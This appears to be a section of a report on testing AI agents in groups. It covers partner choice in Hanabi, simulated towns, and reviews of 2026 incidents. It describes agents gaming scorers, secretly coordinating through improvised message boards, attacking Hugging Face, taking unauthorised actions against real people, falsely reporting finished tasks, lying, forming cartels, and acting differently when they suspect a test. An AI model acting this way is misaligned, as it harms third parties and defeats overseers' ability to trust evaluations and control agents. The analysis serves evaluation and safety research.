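A mixed team sometimes scores between what its members score in teams of their own copies. In Hanabi, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with its own copies and o4-mini averaged 11.3. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that teams of one Grok agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two. The other experiments show that this pattern does not hold generally, so testers cannot rely on uniform teams' scores to estimate a mixed team's score.

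The order in which partners act can matter too. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes, alone and in pairs. Many that did well alone did much worse when they had to collaborate, but having a stronger model start before handing over to a weaker one recovered much of the loss. Knowing which models are in a group is therefore not enough to predict how well the group will do.

### Which strangers to test with

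The results of tests with unfamiliar partners depend on which partners the designers choose. Melting Pot's designers decided how the background agents should behave, and Concordia's organisers did the same for most of theirs. An agent may pass because the sample left out partners it would have failed with. Even partners that are diverse and absent from training are not necessarily representative of those an agent will meet. Chirra and colleagues make a similar point when explaining why they used few unfamiliar partners.

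Their own Hanabi results show how much the choice of partner matters. The table gives average scores with four kinds of partner, including a bot that follows written conventions used by human players.

| Agent | Itself | Agents from the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot using human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
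| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra hybrid, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning trains agents not to read private meanings into earlier moves. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play while imitating a program that Astra wrote from the conventions.

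Self-play with added randomness has the lowest score with both kinds of human-like partner, even though it has almost no gap between self-play and cross-play and so, by that measure, has solved the problem Hu and colleagues identified. Chirra and colleagues count a game as zero if the players make three mistakes, so an average of 4.41 probably means that most games ended that way. Giving Fable the conventions raised its programs' score with the bot that follows them, but slightly lowered their score with the bots trained on human games.

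Competitive games have the same problem. In the card game in *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), training an agent partly against fixed outside opponents lowered its rank among agents from the same training league but made it the strongest against every outside opponent tested. The best agent was different under each of three reasonable criteria.

Adding more partners answers the objection only if they differ in ways that affect the results. A tester should start with the kinds of agents that the tested agent is likely to meet, then leave out one whole kind at a time, such as every model from one developer or every agent that uses a certain convention. If results with the remaining kinds repeatedly predict results with the missing one, that gives some reason to expect they will also predict results with a new kind. Leaving out one random starting point at a time would not show this.

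The sample should also include selfish, unskilled and stubborn partners, in both small and large numbers, and some partners trained specifically to exploit the agent. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a Melting Pot contest with 26 entries, records which of 16 demands each of the 51 scenarios makes on an agent, so a tester can see which combinations of demands are missing.

Researchers should report results for each kind of partner as well as the average. An agent that scores 24 with 19 kinds of partner and 0 with the twentieth still averages 22.8, which looks excellent.

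An agent can work well with every partner in a good sample and still fail with others. Suppose a tester draws 20 partners independently from those the agent will meet, and the agent works well with all of them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it could still fail with up to 14 per cent of partners, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Twenty copies of one model would provide much weaker evidence, since they might all share the same conventions. The calculation also assumes that the partners stay the same, so a tester would need to draw a new sample when a widely used model changes.

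## Whether results from simulated populations hold in deployed systems

Deployed agents can also meet partners that no tester chose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the British government each ran evaluations in which agents were supposed to work alone. Some of the agents found ways to leave messages for one another, which turned the isolated tests into tests of populations. Anderson reviewed both cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation that August in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

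### Isolated tests that became populations

OpenAI's agents were working in separate closed environments on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat. One agent had set up the board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately, and more than 50 others posted within a few hours. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

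According to Anderson, agents used methods that others had shared, and one reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". Similarly, in Vaid's coding experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In both cases, at least some agents had no honest way to succeed, or believed they had none.

The incident is weaker evidence of peer influence than the experiments because it has no comparison group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore self-selected, and the 700 that joined the attack do not show how often an ordinary agent would follow its peers. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. Most of the activity came from an internal model, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6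 Sol.

The second case comes from *Incident Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these.

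AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. Agents sometimes behaved the same way without this mistake, so it only partly explains their behavior.

Once agents could read one another's messages, the runs were no longer single-agent evaluations. One agent's discovery could raise the scores of many others, so treating the runs as independent would have meant misreading the results. A laboratory that wants to measure an agent alone has to check that its agents cannot communicate, including through files left by earlier runs.

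Anderson's third case is different because people designed the interaction. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents. A test of one agent with one piece would have shown it doing ordinary work. The harm came from combining the pieces, and no agent had to influence another's judgement.

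### What the laboratories had already seen

OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation that Greenblatt cites. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about a month after an internal team noticed an agent using the board. Staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

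So running many agents had revealed the problem by accident, and OpenAI did not treat it as a reason to stop. AISI, by contrast, says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

Planned group tests remain rare. Anderson found little in the laboratories' system cards beyond a few capability tests and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Claude agents in the Arena lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. It left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. A group test thus led a developer to change a model, although the Arena is still a simulation.

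### Agents in public and in a live laboratory

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers field evidence on a much larger scale, but the findings conflict. *MoltNet* reports that agents converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce them across community boundaries. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found neither mutual influence nor consensus.

Both could be right, because an agent can pick up a community's style from the posts it reads without any other agent having a lasting influence on it. Agents might also converge without influencing one another if copies of the same model respond similarly to the same topic. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving some copies of an agent only a community's name and others the name and recent posts. To test whether approval maintains a norm, they could hide votes and critical replies from some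 agents and see whether those agents still follow it.

An account's behaviour may also reflect its human owner, who can write its persona or tell it what to post. If many owners give similar instructions, their accounts will look as though they have developed a norm. Researchers cannot easily rule this out from posts alone.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues could see more of the human involvement because they ran the agents themselves. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines.

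The team describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. The team also reports that unsafe practices spread between agents.

But people started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the features that let them act on a schedule, and they kept asking for instructions even when told to work independently. Many of the failures began with a person's request, so testing one agent with a scripted stranger could have revealed some of them. The study is therefore better evidence that agents fail in realistic conditions than that other agents cause the failures.

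Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible, not to estimate how often they occur. Their agents also had more freedom than the software's makers recommend for security, since the makers did not intend several people to share one agent.

### Five simulated towns

Long simulations can include tools and memory without exposing the public to harm. In Emergence World, the simulated towns mentioned earlier, Akkil and colleagues gave ten agents more than 120 tools, three kinds of memory, and live news and weather. The agents could pass laws by vote, and they died if they ran out of energy. Each agent had its own role, and written rules forbade theft, violence and arson.

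The table compares how each model behaved in a town of its own with how it behaved in the mixed town, where three of the ten agents survived.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
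| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok agents all died within four days, while Akkil and colleagues counted 683 crimes but no deaths in the Gemini town. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, with few crimes and no votes. The Claude agents committed no crimes and cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents begging for credits claimed to have none, although the town's accounts showed they had some. A test that counted only crimes would not have counted this deception.

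Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. The tenfold drop for Grok is weaker support for this than it looks, because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles. The Grok town had them in the other seven roles too, including one that called for physical confrontation. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

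The change for Claude is based on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while the third committed only three. So even within the same town, a model's average can poorly predict how a particular agent behaves.

### Prompts and chance

The instructions partly encouraged the violence. Agents had to keep up a score called Influence, and their prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, though it also said that physical violence was a crime. Every model received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why Claude and Gemini behaved so differently. But the number of crimes is weak evidence of how often deployed agents would attack one another without such an incentive.

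Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they give detailed figures for only one run of each. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found large differences between runs. The original software was not available, so they rebuilt a smaller version of the town from the published prompts and logs and ran it 79 times with a newer Grok model. Under one set of rules, five runs produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes.

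One agent, Anchor, committed 90 per cent of the crimes in one study and 86 per cent in another. Its role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontation was one of the suggested means. In the original mixed town, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed only three violations. Neither the role nor the model alone explains the crimes, since the other nine Grok agents committed few. A tester would have to examine the combination of model and role.

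The two towns are not fully comparable because most crimes in the rebuilt one were acts of intimidation, which the original count left out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had also raised the reward for crime until a trial town produced at least ten crimes a day. Their results are useful for comparing rules within the rebuilt town, but not for estimating crime rates elsewhere.

They also tested what happens when agents have different owners, which most simulations leave out. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and had one organisation run the platform. When that organisation followed the rules, no crimes occurred. In another version, a script made it cheat by exempting its own agents from the rules and accusing innocent ones. Its agents then committed 71 crimes, and the platform rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false accusations.

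When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions. The design guaranteed much of this result, and the researchers had invented the checking system. The victims' reactions were less predictable. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the platform had upheld none. They never proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. A population test run by one honest operator would not show how agents respond when the operator cheats.

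### When agents suspect a test

Realistic tools and owners do not help much if the agents still think they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) describes a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour in the test is harder to interpret when the model has considered this possibility.

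An invented example shows the size of the possible error. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 per cent.

If it suspects a test only 20 per cent of the time in real use, the rate there is

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 10 = 8.2 per cent.

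If an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, more test runs would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong rate. The calculation is the same for solo and group tests, so this problem is no reason to prefer either. It could be worse in a group, because an agent that mentions its suspicion adds the idea to every other agent's history. Comparing solo and group results removes the problem only if suspicion changes both by the same amount.

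An agent that suspects its situation isn't real won't necessarily behave better. If it thinks its victims are imaginary, it may do things it would otherwise refuse. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional exercise.

### Checking the simulation and testing the system

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six criteria for social simulations with language models. The agents should have different profiles, interact with one another and remember what happened. The prompts should not dictate the result, the agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the outcome with real data.

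Emergence World does well on the first three criteria but less well on the fourth, because of how its prompt mentions punching. The agents also knew from the first line of the prompt that they were in a world built for AI agents. The criteria mainly concern simulations of human societies, so for the sixth criterion a safety tester would need records from deployed agents instead of data about people.

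Some of the criteria are much easier to check than others. A researcher can remove a leading sentence and repeat the run to see whether the wording caused the result, or ask a fresh copy of the model what the experiment is about to see whether it recognises the set-up. Both checks need little more than extra queries to the model. Comparing the outcome with real deployments is much harder, because companies have to share their logs and protect their customers' privacy.

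Replaying an incident is another test that takes fairly few resources. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that put Claude models into the situation from the AISI incident. The model involved in the incident began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and newer models in 0 to 13 per cent. A replay uses a history that occurred and can show whether a new model would repeat a known failure, but it cannot reveal a failure that no one has seen. A model exposed to accounts of the incident may also recognise it.

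Finding new failures takes many runs of a whole population. If a failure occurs in one population in 20, a tester needs 59 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues limited the model charges for some two-day runs to $10, then raised the limit to $14 for runs that needed it. At $14 each, 59 runs would cost about $830. Even a small company could afford that, but each run would cover only two simulated days with ten agents, 39 tools and one model.

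Akkil and colleagues want safety certification to test models in representative mixtures and under deployment conditions. Such tests could detect slow changes and harmful combinations of models, but would require longer runs and access to other developers' agents. The simulated towns diverged within the first week, which suggests that a shorter test might be enough. No one has yet tested this by using the first few days of new towns to forecast their later behavior.

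A trial with real tools, like the one in *Agents of Chaos*, can reveal faults in accounts, permissions and memory that a simulated town leaves out. It requires skilled people and carries some risk, even on isolated machines. The staged trials described earlier would limit the damage but take longer.

Who can run these tests depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A single organisation can test everything before release. Several organisations would have to agree on a joint test and on who may stop it. In an open environment, nobody can assemble the whole population in advance, so testing has to continue as monitoring after release.

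Monitoring limits harm only if someone notices the problem and is prepared to act on it. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to watch evaluations as they happen and to restrict internet access more tightly, which will make some tests less realistic.
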